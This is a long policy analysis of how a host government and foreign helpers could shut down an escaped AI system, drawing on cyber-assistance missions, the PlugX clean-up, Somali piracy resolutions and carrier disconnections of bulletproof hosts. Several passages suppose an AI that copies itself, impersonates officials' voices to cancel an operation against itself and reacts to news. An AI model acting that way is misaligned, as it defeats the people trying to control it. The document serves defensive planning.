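Before leaving, the team deletes its accounts and tools, gives the host a log of everything it did, and checks that the system has not started again. A team that keeps a hidden account on the network has gone beyond the host's consent, even if it created the account lawfully.

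### Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro in 2022

Three governments went through much of this process in 2022. In April, the criminal group Conti stole and encrypted data at Costa Rica's finance ministry and then attacked other public bodies, about 27 in all. The group demanded $10 million and later $20 million, and the government refused to pay. Tax and customs systems went down, and traders had to switch to paper. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on May 8, his first day in office.

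Spain supplied Costa Rica with protective software, and the United States, Israel and Microsoft also helped. The customs system still took about two months to restore. On May 31, a second group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which had to switch off its digital patient records. In March 2023 the United States announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defenses. The foreign help sped up recovery and paid for later improvements, but it came too late to prevent the second attack.

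Albania shut down its online government services in July 2022 after an attack that American investigators attributed to Iran. The intruders had been inside the network for about 14 months. Microsoft and the FBI helped investigate. Albania broke off relations with Iran on September 7, and within days another attack disrupted the border police's computer system. A team from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, then spent about three months searching Albanian networks. The same Iranian group later attacked the parliament in December 2023 and the statistics office early in 2024.

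Montenegro asked for help in late August 2022, when ransomware infected about 150 computers at ten government institutions. The FBI and France's cybersecurity agency sent specialists. Officials first blamed Russia, but a criminal group called Cuba claimed the attack. American military teams had worked with Montenegro on its networks in 2018 and 2019, but this did not prevent the attack.

Consent was easy to get because these governments all had legal authority over the computers and wanted help, and two of them were close NATO allies of the United States. Even so, outsiders arrived after the damage was done and worked for weeks or months, while a loss of control over an AI system might leave only hours to respond. But switching off one system is a smaller job than rebuilding a ministry's records, so a shutdown would take less time than these recoveries did.

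### Hunt forward missions

The Albanian deployment was a "hunt forward" mission, in which Cyber Command sends a team at a government's invitation to look for intruders on networks that the host has selected. The team generally leaves the host's staff to remove any intruders it finds. MeriTalk (2024) reports that the Cyber Command force responsible made about five such deployments in 2018 and expected about 25 in 2024. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026), the head of Cyber Command, told the Senate that the total had passed a hundred, in more than 30 countries, with over two dozen missions in 2025.

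The published results are mostly counts of activity. According to SecurityWeek, one year's missions led to the release of more than 90 malware samples, which defenders elsewhere could use. Cyber Command does not publish how often its teams find an intruder or how long the host takes to remove the intruder. The missions show that dozens of governments will let a foreign military onto their networks. Countries that have hosted a mission also have people who know whom to call and an agreement they could reuse.

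### Removing PlugX from other countries' computers

France led the closest known equivalent to a remote shutdown with the host government's consent, an operation against the PlugX malware. PlugX lets hackers control a computer remotely, and one version spreads by itself through USB drives. American prosecutors attribute that version to a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government. Infected computers regularly contacted a single internet address for instructions.

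In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. The two researchers who did it, Aimé and Meslay, report in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that their server received about a thousand requests a second. Over six months they counted 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day.

PlugX had weak encryption and no way to check that its instructions came from the hackers, so Sekoia could have sent commands to all these machines. The researchers found two ways to clean them. One reply from the server could trigger a delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX, but this left infected USB drives untouched. A sequence of six replies could install a small program that also cleaned any drive plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay considered the second method very intrusive because it deleted files and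 rearranged folders on people's drives.

Instead of sending either, Sekoia proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's police or incident-response team would decide for its own networks. It made a public appeal in April 2024, and French authorities later offered the tool to partner countries through Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and ten, about 6 percent of the countries with infections, went ahead.

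Sekoia built a website for the purpose in a week. Officials from a participating country logged in, saw statistics on infected machines and selected the networks or address ranges they wanted to clean. When a machine on one of these next contacted the server, the server sent the command and recorded this. The Paris prosecutor's office and a cyber unit of the French gendarmerie supervised the work. Most of the cleaning used the simpler delete command.

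The operation began on July 18, 2024. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the first hundred or so beneficiaries were in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria. By December, the server had sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address. Several machines can share one address, so nobody knows exactly how many computers the operation cleaned.

Those 5,539 addresses are far fewer than the 90,000 or more that were active each day. Sekoia said that the countries that asked for disinfection were not the most infected, and that some selected only particular networks. Digital Watch's *Malware tied to China detected in more than 170 countries, researchers say* lists Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia as the countries with the most infections. Even a free and technically simple offer can therefore fail to reach the most infected countries.

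#### The American warrants

The FBI's part shows the legal work behind each country's consent. The FBI wanted to delete software from infected computers whose owners had done nothing wrong and mostly did not know about the infection. An agent set out the plan in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. A federal rule lets one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need a separate warrant in each district.

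The FBI used the French-held server to request each infected machine's internet address, then sent the delete command only to machines in the United States. It had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrants did not let agents read or copy the owners' files. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed nine of them between August 28, 2024, and January 3, 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. The published figures do not show whether Sekoia's total includes them.

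Owners learned of the operation only afterwards, through their internet providers and public notices. The FBI feared that publicity would give the hackers a chance to change the malware, according to The Stack's *PlugX*. Secrecy would matter even more if the target were an AI system that could read the news itself.

#### How far PlugX resembles an AI system

The legal model applies well to AI infrastructure. One country can hold the technical means while the host government decides whether to use them on its own territory, with a log as evidence that nobody exceeded what the host approved. This suits a government that is willing to act but lacks engineers, and it doesn't require sending foreign staff into the country.

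The technical method used against PlugX would not work well against an escaped AI system. PlugX contained its own off switch, contacted a server that anyone could take over, and did not react when its copies disappeared. An escaped AI system is unlikely to have any of these weaknesses. The nearest equivalent would be control of the cloud account or management software that runs its machines. The cloud provider has that control, but a foreign government usually does not.

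In either case, the cleaning could not reach offline computers, and an infected USB drive could restart the infection months later, much as a dormant copy could restart an AI system. The method also relied on internet addresses to determine which country's consent applied, so in occupied Ukraine, where registries and location services disagree, the wrong government could authorize the command.

Nearly three months passed between Sekoia's appeal and the first removals, although the portal took only a week to build. Legal and diplomatic work probably took up most of those three months. A government that wants to consent within hours has to do that work beforehand.

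### Teams and reserves on call

The Cybersecurity Reserve is one of two standing sources of help created by the European Union. Set up under a law that took effect in February 2025, it pays private companies to be available for serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs it with €36 million over three years. EU members can call on it, and so can countries associated with the EU's digital funding program if their agreements provide for it. Malaysia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Indonesia are not among them. The law allows up to 48 hours just to answer a member state's request, which is longer than the 30 hours the system needed in the earlier invented example.

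The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are a separate, Lithuanian-led military project that pools government specialists from several member states. The participating countries activated a team for Ukraine on February 22, 2022, but Russia's full-scale invasion two days later disrupted the plan. Teams have since helped Moldova check its networks, including before elections, and they work best when the host can anticipate the threat.

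The US State Department used its FALCON program to pay for specialists who could leave at short notice. It first deployed the program in November 2024, when ransomware hit Costa Rica's state oil company, Recope. American experts reached the company within days, while staff processed fuel sales by hand. Two months later, the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and later reorganized the State Department, including the bureau responsible for cyber assistance. It is uncertain whether FALCON could still send a team that quickly, so a host state should find out before an emergency.

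None of these programs was designed for AI. Their staff know how to find intruders and restore networks, but may never have worked on a cluster of AI chips. A host government would probably need a cloud company's engineers as well.

### An agreement made in advance

A government could settle most of the terms before any emergency. In plain words, an agreement on AI shutdowns might read as follows:

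1. This agreement applies when there is good evidence that an AI system on servers in the host state is outside its operator's control and is causing serious harm or preparing to copy itself.
2. Any one of five named host officials can activate it by telephone. At least one is on duty at all times. The assisting state calls back on a fixed number and asks for a code word.
3. The assisting state may send or connect only people from an agreed list of agencies and companies.
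4. They may trace the system, cut its network links, end its program and switch off its machines, in that order where time allows. Cutting power to a whole building needs a second approval.
5. They may not enter military networks, data embassies or other listed sites without separate permission.
6. The host directs the work, and one of its engineers watches every step.
7. Nobody takes a copy of the model out of the country. The host keeps the disks under seal, and both sides keep the logs.
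8. The assisting state pays for damage it causes by going beyond its instructions. The host bears the damage it accepted when it gave approval.
9. Permission ends after 72 hours unless the host renews it. The host can withdraw it sooner, using the same telephone procedure.
10. Both governments publish an account within 60 days.

The second clause matters most for speed. A treaty that let the assisting state act without a call would be faster, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly consent to force so far in advance. The University of Graz describes an article by de Wet on this question, and the Institut de Droit International would require a fresh request for troops. One short call from a duty officer satisfies the stricter view and takes only minutes. The code word guards against a capable AI system imitating an official's voice, either to start an operation against another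 target or to call off the one against itself.

The eighth clause deals with an old uncertainty about whether consent covers everything that follows from an act or only what the consenting state could reasonably foresee. A speaker raised this question in a debate, recorded by the United Nations, on an earlier draft of the consent rule. The speaker imagined an official who allowed a foreign nuclear plant to dispose of radioactive waste, which then caused damage. For a data center, the assisting state can reduce the problem by telling the duty officer, before the officer consents, which other services share the machines.

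The host also needs a domestic law that lets its officials act on private property to carry out the agreement. The 1986 treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents settles some similar questions between states, including who directs a visiting team.

### Spying, dependence and backlash

A host has good reason to suspect that a visiting cyber team will collect intelligence. In GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First 'Hunt Forward' Operation in Latin America*, an American general said the purpose of such missions is to "learn something on someone else's network" and bring it home to protect American systems. General Rudd, who commands Cyber Command, also directs the National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic surveillance.

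The host can limit what visitors learn by choosing which networks they can access, recording every session and having its own staff type the commands. It can also ask for civilian experts or for help from a third country. These measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because a skilled team learns something about a network by seeing how it is built. The risk should be small if the team needs access only to a single rented server, but it is much greater if the government has to open its central ministry network.

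Dependence on foreign help is harder to fix. A government that expects foreigners to come may put off training its own engineers, and the foreigners may be busy. Rudd told the Senate that his forces are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment." If an AI system spread to ten countries at once, all ten would ask for help, and the assisting states would probably protect their own networks first. Agreements with several helpers would make a host less likely to be left without help, as would long-term training. But a host that can at least isolate a building by itself is much safer than one that has several agreements but no staff of its own on duty.

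Backlash at home can end an operation before it is finished. Mali welcomed French troops against armed groups, but its later military government told them to leave in February 2022, and the last left in August. A few engineers on a three-day visit are less visible than an army, but hosts often keep even those visits quiet, and the American general did not name the Latin American country. Secrecy protects an operation under way, but if a newspaper reveals months later that foreign soldiers were inside a national network, the government will find it harder to invite them again. A host government would do better to follow the FBI's approach to PlugX, which was to stay silent during the work and give notice soon afterwards.

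## Security Council authorization to fight piracy in Somali waters

In 2008, Somalia's transitional government told the United Nations Security Council that it could not police its waters and agreed to let foreign warships do so. The Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, authorized the warships to use force and kept renewing the authorization until December 2021. Few precedents come closer to international permission for outsiders to act when a government wants a danger stopped but cannot stop it.

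### Where the law of piracy ended

Article 105 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows any state to seize a pirate ship and arrest the people on board, but only on the high seas or in another place outside every state's jurisdiction. Territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the coast, belong to the coastal state. An attack on a ship there is classed as armed robbery at sea rather than piracy, and the coastal state is responsible for stopping it.

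That division works badly when the coastal state has no working coast guard. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and in 2008 the transitional government controlled little of the country. Dryad Global's *Is Somali piracy finally under control* describes how pirates used the territorial waters as a refuge. A warship could chase them up to the 12-mile line, but crossing it without permission would violate Somali sovereignty.

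The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that collects reports of attacks on ships, recorded 111 incidents in the Gulf of Aden and off Somalia's east coast in 2008. Pirates hijacked 42 vessels in those incidents, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Pirate attacks off Somalia already surpass 2008 figures* (2009). They had also hijacked ships of the World Food Programme, which was delivering food to Somalia.

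### Resolution 1816, clause by clause

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1816 on June 2, 2008, at a 25-minute meeting. *Security Council Condemns Acts of Piracy, Armed Robbery off Somalia’s Coast* (United Nations, 2008) contains the full text. The resolution was based on a letter of February 27, in which Somalia's UN ambassador conveyed his government's consent to urgent help in securing its waters. According to paragraph 9, the Council gave its authorization only after receiving this letter.

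The preamble refers to the government's "lack of capacity" to catch pirates or patrol the coast. Somalia's weakness was obvious, so the Council did not have to investigate whether the government was pretending to be unable to act.

Paragraph 7 of the resolution allowed certain states to enter Somali territorial waters, inside the 12-mile limit, and use "all necessary means" there, which is the Council's usual phrase for permission to use force. The permission lasted six months. It covered only states that were cooperating with the transitional government and whose names that government had given to the UN Secretary-General in advance, so Somalia could keep a country off the list. In those waters, listed states could do only what international law already allowed against pirates on the high seas.

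To limit side effects, the Council asked the navies in paragraph 8 not to hinder other countries' ships from passing peacefully through the area. In paragraph 11, it called on states to work out which of them would prosecute captured pirates. It asked for a report from the participating states within three months and another from the Secretary-General within five. It said it would consider renewing the authorization if Somalia asked.

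Paragraph 9 also limited the permission to Somalia and stated that it did not establish customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law. Without that statement, a government might later have cited the Somali operation as evidence of a general right to chase pirates into any weak state's waters.

Indonesia explained most fully why it wanted that limit. Before the vote, its delegate, Hasan Kleib, called the Convention on the Law of the Sea "the constitution of the ocean" and objected to anything that might rewrite it (UN Security Council, *5902nd meeting*, 2008). He treated Somalia's request and consent as the legal basis for the resolution, and urged caution about addressing piracy "in other parts of the globe."

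Indonesia borders the Strait of Malacca, where pirates were active in the early 2000s, and in 2004 Indonesia and Malaysia rejected American patrols there. An open-ended precedent might have applied to Indonesia next, though Kleib did not name another coast. Countries that host data centers, which now include Indonesia, would have the same reason to demand such a clause in a resolution on AI.

### A longer term, then action on land

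The Council adopted two more resolutions in December 2008, each after a new letter from Somalia.

| Resolution | Somali letter | Adopted | Days between | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | February 27 | June 2 | 96 | Entry into territorial waters for six months |
| 1846 | November 20 | December 2 | 12 | The same for twelve months, with regional organizations added |
| 1851 | December 9 | December 16 | 7 | Action on land until December 2, 2009 |

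The regional organizations mattered because the European Union was about to start its own naval operation, Atalanta. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use ‘All Necessary Means’* (2008) shows that Indonesia supported Resolution 1846 on the understanding that it would not create customary law either.

Resolution 1851 let cooperating states take "all necessary measures that are appropriate in Somalia," provided they respected humanitarian and human rights law. The vote was unanimous, but the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Authorizes States to Use Land-Based Operations in Somalia* (2008), shows more division. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, argued that operations at sea were not enough and that pursuing pirates on land would have a significant impact. South Africa's delegate feared that innocent Somalis could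 become victims. Belgium's delegate called the power exceptional and wanted strict controls on it. Costa Rica's delegate would have liked the key paragraph to refer to the Somali government's "last word."

States seldom openly used their power to act on land. The clearest case came on May 15, 2012, when a helicopter from the EU force destroyed boats and supplies on a beach near the pirate base of Haradheere. The EU had extended its mandate to the shore only two months earlier, and its troops did not land. American commandos had gone inland that January, but to free two aid workers from kidnappers. Foreign forces therefore have very little experience of seizing or disabling equipment on land under the resolution.

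### Why the Council used its binding powers

Somalia's consent would normally have been enough for foreign forces to enter lawfully. France relied on such consent in April 2008, before any of these resolutions, when its commandos captured six men on Somali soil after pirates released a French yacht. Yet the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states and authorize force once it finds a threat to international peace.

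One reason Somalia's consent might not have been enough was the arms embargo the Council had imposed on the country in 1992. A foreign force that brought weapons ashore might have breached the embargo, and Somalia could not waive a rule that bound every UN member. Resolution 1851 therefore exempted weapons and equipment meant solely for the use of the states taking part.

The Council's decision also protected the navies if anyone later disputed Somalia's consent. The transitional government controlled little territory, and the Secretary-General warned in December 2008 that a split between its president and prime minister could affect how it functioned. A rival authority might have rejected the government's letters of consent. Some contributing countries need an international mandate before they send forces. Germany's constitution, for instance, generally allows armed missions abroad only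 within a system of collective security such as the UN.

In practice, the authorization still depended on Somalia's consent. Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021) notes that the Council repeatedly affirmed the need for Somalia's written consent before each adoption or renewal. The Council could have used Chapter VII to override a refusal, but it never did so in Somalia's case.

In an AI emergency, the Council would also have to decide what threatens the peace. South Africa's delegate insisted in June 2008 that the threat was the situation in Somalia and that piracy was only a symptom, and the resolution follows that wording. Other host states would probably prefer similar wording for AI, since it would not implicate their own data centers. But the Council would find it hard to describe Malaysia as a threat to international peace because the country lacked an engineer who could find one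 server. It might have to name the escaped system as the threat, which would set the kind of general precedent Indonesia feared.

### Libya, where the Council stopped at the high seas

Resolution 2240 of October 2015 was much narrower. Smugglers were sending migrants from Libya, which then had two rival governments, across the Mediterranean in overcrowded boats. The EU planned to start on the high seas, move into Libyan territorial waters and then act against the smugglers' boats on shore. The EU needed Libyan consent or a Council mandate for the later phases, and obtained neither.

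For one year, the resolution let states inspect vessels on the high seas off Libya that they had reasonable grounds to suspect of smuggling, and seize those they confirmed were used for it. They first had to try in good faith to get the consent of the country where the vessel was registered. Fourteen members voted in favor and Venezuela abstained. The EU operation ended in 2020 without entering Libyan waters, so it never reached the beaches where the smugglers launched their boats.

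A similar resolution on AI would let outsiders act against copies of a system outside the host state. That could slow the system's spread, but the original servers would keep running.

### Attacks from 2008 to 2013

Piracy fell sharply while the Somali authorization was in force, but only after three years. The first row below is the International Maritime Bureau's count. The rows from 2009 on are the EU force's yearly figures, as reported in Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!*.

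| Year | Attacks | Hijackings | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 163 | 46 | 28% |
| 2010 | 174 | 47 | 27% |
| 2011 | 176 | about 24 | about 14% |
| 2012 | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| 2013 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The Bureau's totals for the later years are higher than the EU force's, at 237 incidents in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy, IMB report reveals* (2014). The EU force counted suspicious events separately, listing 166 in 2011, which may explain part of the gap. Both series fall sharply after 2011.

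At the worst point, in January 2011, pirates held 32 ships and 736 hostages, according to the *Mission* page of EUNAVFOR Atalanta, the EU force. By then, foreign navies had had permission to enter Somali waters for two and a half years. They could lawfully approach captured ships near the coast, but storming one could have killed the hostages.

### Rival explanations for the fall

The success rate halved in 2011, while the number of attacks hardly changed. The next year, the number of attacks fell by four-fifths. This suggests that ships first became harder to capture and that many pirates then gave up.

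Armed guards and better-prepared ships fit that sequence well. Shipping companies hired many more guards from about 2011, and pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship with armed guards aboard in those years. Crews also sailed faster, posted lookouts, strung razor wire along the rails and prepared citadels, rooms where they could lock themselves in and call for help. Pirates who board a ship but cannot reach its crew have no hostages and may be unable to sail it. The UN Secretary-General's *The situation with respect to piracy and armed robbery at sea* (2022) notes that South Korea made citadels compulsory for vessels in high-risk areas.

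The International Maritime Bureau gave navies much of the credit for the fall in piracy. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Piracy falls in 2012* mentions pre-emptive strikes and action against "mother ships," the larger vessels that pirates use to launch small boats far from shore. The naval effort was large. India told the UN that it had escorted 3,440 merchant vessels between 2008 and 2022. But warships had patrolled since late 2008 without reducing the number of attacks. If navies caused the fall, they probably did so through more aggressive tactics.

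Prosecutions are a weaker explanation. The Council complained in Resolution 1851 that gaps in national law and capacity had led states to release some captured pirates. Trials became more common later, but EUNAVFOR Atalanta's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) reports that the EU force had transferred 177 suspects since 2009, of whom courts convicted 145. The number transferred over that whole period is about the same as the number of attacks in 2010 alone. Other navies also handed over suspects, and long prison sentences may have deterred some recruits, but any one pirate's risk of prosecution stayed fairly low.

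There is less evidence of a lasting change ashore. The Secretary-General's 2022 report cites an assessment that pirate groups had moved into less risky businesses but could still return to piracy. Somalia's navy and coast guard mostly operated around the port of Mogadishu. MarineLink's *Iran-Linked Oil Tanker Attacked by Somalian Pirates* (2026) quotes the researcher Timothy Walker, who describes piracy as "suppressed" but never fully eradicated.

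These measures overlapped too much for their effects to be separated using yearly totals. Permission to enter territorial waters probably helped by denying pirates a refuge, but the timing makes it unlikely to have been the main cause. Shipowners' own precautions seem to have mattered at least as much, and they did not need the Council's approval.

### How Somalia ended the authorization

By late 2021, Somalia wanted the authorization to end. It argued that piracy had declined and that its own government should take over more of the work. The United States, which drafted the resolutions, proposed renewing the authorization for the usual twelve months, and Somalia eventually offered two. According to Security Council Report, the United States then suggested six months while EU members of the Council held out for twelve, before the parties settled on three.

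According to Garowe Online's *Anti-piracy mission risks ejection from Somalia*, Somalia also wanted foreign partners to strengthen its coast guard instead of policing the region, and to do more about illegal fishing and toxic waste dumping. It wanted any long-term resolution to contain less negative language about the country.

On February 26, 2022, Somalia's ambassador told the Council that his country no longer requested renewal. The summary of his *Letter dated 26 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative of Somalia* (2022) gives the reason as four years without a recorded attack. That was not quite accurate, because gunmen had attacked a Turkish cargo ship in Somali territorial waters in August 2021, as Janes reported. The authorization lapsed on March 3 without an announcement from the Council.

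International naval operations in the territorial sea then stopped. The EU force continued on the high seas, where the ordinary law of piracy still applied. Agence Europe's *EU is working on alternatives for Operation Atalanta* had reported in January that EU diplomats expected the EU to lose its legal basis for fighting armed robbery in Somali waters if the resolution ended.

Foreign navies could still get permission directly from Somalia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/1059* (2024) allows the EU force to operate in the territorial sea "where so authorised by the Somali government." Permission now depends on Somalia's consent, without a Security Council decision.

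### The return of piracy

The pirates returned in force almost two years later. In December 2023 they hijacked the cargo ship *Ruen*. Indian marines freed the crew in March 2024, after the pirates had taken the ship back out to the high seas. The owners of another ship, the *Abdullah*, reportedly paid $4 million for its release.

The timing again makes it hard to attribute the attacks to the end of the authorization. The shipping industry stopped classing the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area in January 2023, and experts cited in gCaptain's *EU Extends Naval Operation Atalanta Until 2027 as Somali Piracy Surges* thought ships had relaxed their precautions as a result. From late 2023, attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement drew warships to the Red Sea. A strong naval response ended this first wave of piracy even though foreign navies no longer had the Council's permission to enter Somali waters.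 There were only five attacks in 2025.

The second wave is worse. RUSI's *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence* counts three commercial vessels hijacked in the almost 14 years before 2026. *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (Faruk, 2026) reports that pirates seized six between April and August 2026. The Institute for Security Studies counted nine vessels for the year by early November, including fishing boats (allAfrica, 2026). MarineLink reports that experts partly blame the war in Iran, which raised the value of oil cargoes and diverted warships.

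In July, pirates were holding four of these ships, with 67 crew members, close to the northern coast, inside the territorial waters where the legal gap had been in 2008. EUNAVFOR Atalanta's *Update of the Ongoing Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026) describes the EU force as monitoring the ships, pressuring the pirates and exchanging information with Somali forces. Pirates still held one of the four, the tanker *Asana*, at the end of November.

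Cooperation of this kind can work without foreign troops ashore. Earlier in 2026, EU ships and aircraft put pressure on a group of pirates from the sea while Somali maritime police worked on land, and the pirates abandoned an Iranian fishing boat. Ships' own defenses also help. When six armed men boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo* on November 28, the crew locked themselves in the citadel and the pirates soon left. The authorities did not disclose why the pirates left (Schuler, 2026, *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe*).

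It has also become less clear who speaks for Somalia. In August 2026, the authorities in Puntland, the semi-autonomous region where most of the pirates are based, demanded an explanation for shelling off their coast by forces they could not identify. The federal defense minister of state replied that only the federal government could authorize such operations, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Says It Is Aware of Military Operations Off Puntland Coast* (2026). A foreign navy therefore needs legal permission from Mogadishu and practical help from Puntland. Lefevre (2026) writes in *Somali Pirates Are Back* that the naval coalition that defeated the earlier pirates is not returning.

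### What a resolution on servers could borrow

A resolution modeled on Resolution 1816 would suit a government that has lost control of the district where a data center stands. The government would consent in writing and name the states allowed to help. The Council would also authorize the help, set an end date, require reports and state that the permission applied nowhere else. If the government was recognized but held little territory, like Yemen's in Aden, the Council's authorization would protect the helping states from later claims that its consent was invalid.

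The powers granted would be harder to define for AI infrastructure than for piracy. Resolution 1816 could refer to what navies may do to pirates on the high seas, because centuries of practice had settled that. No comparable rule lets every state seize computers that run an escaped AI system, so a resolution would have to specify whether a team may isolate the machines, switch them off, copy their disks or destroy them.

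Speed is a more serious obstacle. Even the fastest of the three Somali resolutions took seven days from letter to vote, while the AI system in the earlier invented example needed 30 hours to re-establish itself. The Council can move faster in a crisis. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990, but did not authorize force until late November.

A standing authorization would avoid that delay. Once Resolution 1816 was in force, naval captains did not need new Council approval for each chase. A host state could likewise ask the Council to authorize action in a particular district before anything went wrong there. Few governments would want to, because they would be admitting to investors and rebels that they could not control the district. Somalia's complaint about negative language shows how damaging such wording can be.

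No permanent member used its veto in 2008 because none gained from piracy. China's vice-minister told the Council in December that pirates had attacked six of his country's ships, and Russia's navy was already helping to fight them. In an AI case, a permanent member might be home to the system's developer or to the company renting the servers, and it might veto a resolution so that rival engineers could not get access to a valuable model. The host could still invite help on its own authority, so a veto would deprive it only of the extra legal protection a resolution provides. A veto would matter more if the host's consent were missing or in doubt.

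Private owners would also have different interests. A shipowner whose vessel has been taken by pirates wants the navy to recover it, but a data center owner may still have full use of the building and dozens of paying customers, and would lose money from a shutdown. Article 106 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a partial answer by making a state liable for the loss if it seizes a ship for piracy without adequate grounds. A similar clause for servers would give owners a reason to cooperate and make assisting states more careful about the evidence.

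The greatest difference is that servers are on land. The well-tested part of the Somali precedent covers coastal waters, which warships can reach directly and where there are few bystanders. A team sent to a data center might have to cross a city or a front line. The relevant model for such an operation is Resolution 1851, which authorized action on land in Somalia, but states hardly used it.

The Council could also act without anyone entering the territory. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order member states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" without using force. For a server in Transnistria, such an order could require Moldova and Ukraine to have their carriers cut the cables. The order would not cut off a site with its own satellite dish unless it also covered the satellite company's home state. Any permanent member could veto it.

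## Disconnecting a hosting company through its network suppliers

Carriers can stop serving a data center under their own contracts, without an order from the Security Council, and many are based outside the host state. Since at least 2008, carriers have used this power to cut off hosting companies that rent servers to criminals. These cases are the best available evidence on whether outsiders can isolate a site without action by the host government.

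### How bulletproof hosting works

An ordinary hosting company usually closes a customer's account when it learns that the customer is sending spam or stealing passwords, but a bulletproof host promises not to. KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, uses the term for providers that cultivate a reputation for ignoring complaints and police inquiries. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that one such host, Virtualine, openly advertised for "all illegal/black hat activities."

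Some bulletproof hosts own their machines and internet addresses, while others rent them from legitimate companies and resell them. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers, which are slices of a physical machine, and change addresses often. An operator known as yalishanda placed relays with 19 hosting companies to hide where its customers' websites really ran.

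Removing the operator did surprisingly little to disrupt the hosting. Yalishanda stopped responding to customers in April 2026, while the operator was under house arrest on a Moscow court's order. Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 of the customers' domain names, of which 1,439 were still active in June. About 80 percent of those active domains still led to yalishanda's known machines.

Even a hosting company that ignores every complaint needs other networks to carry its traffic. The rest of the internet can find its addresses only while at least one of those networks passes on its route announcements. These upstream providers tend to have many lawful customers and a reputation to protect, so they may respond to evidence that the host would ignore. If the servers are in a country whose police cannot reach the building, a carrier in Frankfurt or California may still be able to disconnect them.

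### The procedure

Disconnecting a host starts with mapping its links to other networks. Public collectors of route announcements, like those that recorded the changes in Kherson, show which carriers serve each block of addresses. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) maps these links for a German bulletproof host, which had three address blocks under three network numbers and three upstream providers in total. Cutting off only the best-known block would have left the other two online.

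Route records can miss an idle backup line, a satellite dish, or a cable to another tenant in the same building. The colocation operator may know about these, but if it won't cooperate, someone has to inspect the building.

The carriers need evidence they can check. Intel 471 recommends sending a complete package of internet addresses, domain names, times and the related malicious activity. For an AI system, the developer's confirmation that it had lost control of the system would help a great deal. It makes sense to brief all the carriers at the same time, because a host that loses one link is warned and can still use another.

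Each carrier then stops accepting the host's route announcements, and other networks drop the path, usually within minutes. The carrier should also close the physical or virtual port, because the host may still be able to send packets after its routes are withdrawn. It would not receive replies, but one-way traffic is enough to flood a victim or leak data.

A carrier can instead "null-route" a single address, which means discarding all traffic sent to it. This spares the host's other customers, but a system that controls several machines could carry on from another address.

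Finally, somebody has to watch for the host's return, tracking its address blocks and network numbers as well as the company's name, because it may find a new carrier, transfer its addresses to another company or move the servers. The McColo case shows that they should also warn other carriers in advance.

### McColo, November 2008

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. The anti-spam organization Spamhaus believed it was controlled from Moscow. McColo's customers used the servers to control botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders from a central machine. These botnets sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009).

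Researchers had complained about McColo for several years without result. Then the Washington Post showed its findings to the company's two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both disconnected McColo late on November 11, UK time. Six major botnets lost contact with their control servers, and spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level, according to reports at the time.

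McColo was back online four days later. According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, a reseller of network capacity, apparently unaware of the disconnection, had connected McColo to the European carrier Telia at a site in San Jose. Telia canceled the connection within a few hours, but infected computers had already started sending spam again.

The effect of the disconnection was temporary. Some of the control servers' functions soon began moving to hosts in Russia. Spam started to rise again after two weeks and returned to its old level in the second half of March 2009, about four months after the disconnection. In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) also found that total spam recovered, although 87 percent of the regions that sent it had seen some reduction. Google's researchers thought that spammers were adapting to avoid another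 such loss, for instance by running botnets below full capacity.

Four months is a disappointing result against spam, but it would be a very long time in an AI emergency, because a host government with outside help might need only days to get engineers into the building. The recovery also came from servers elsewhere, and McColo's own servers stayed cut off after the Telia episode.

### Why measurements of the effect differed

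Reported falls in spam after the McColo disconnection ranged from 5 percent to 90 percent. Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60 percent. Much of the variation came from people measuring in different places.

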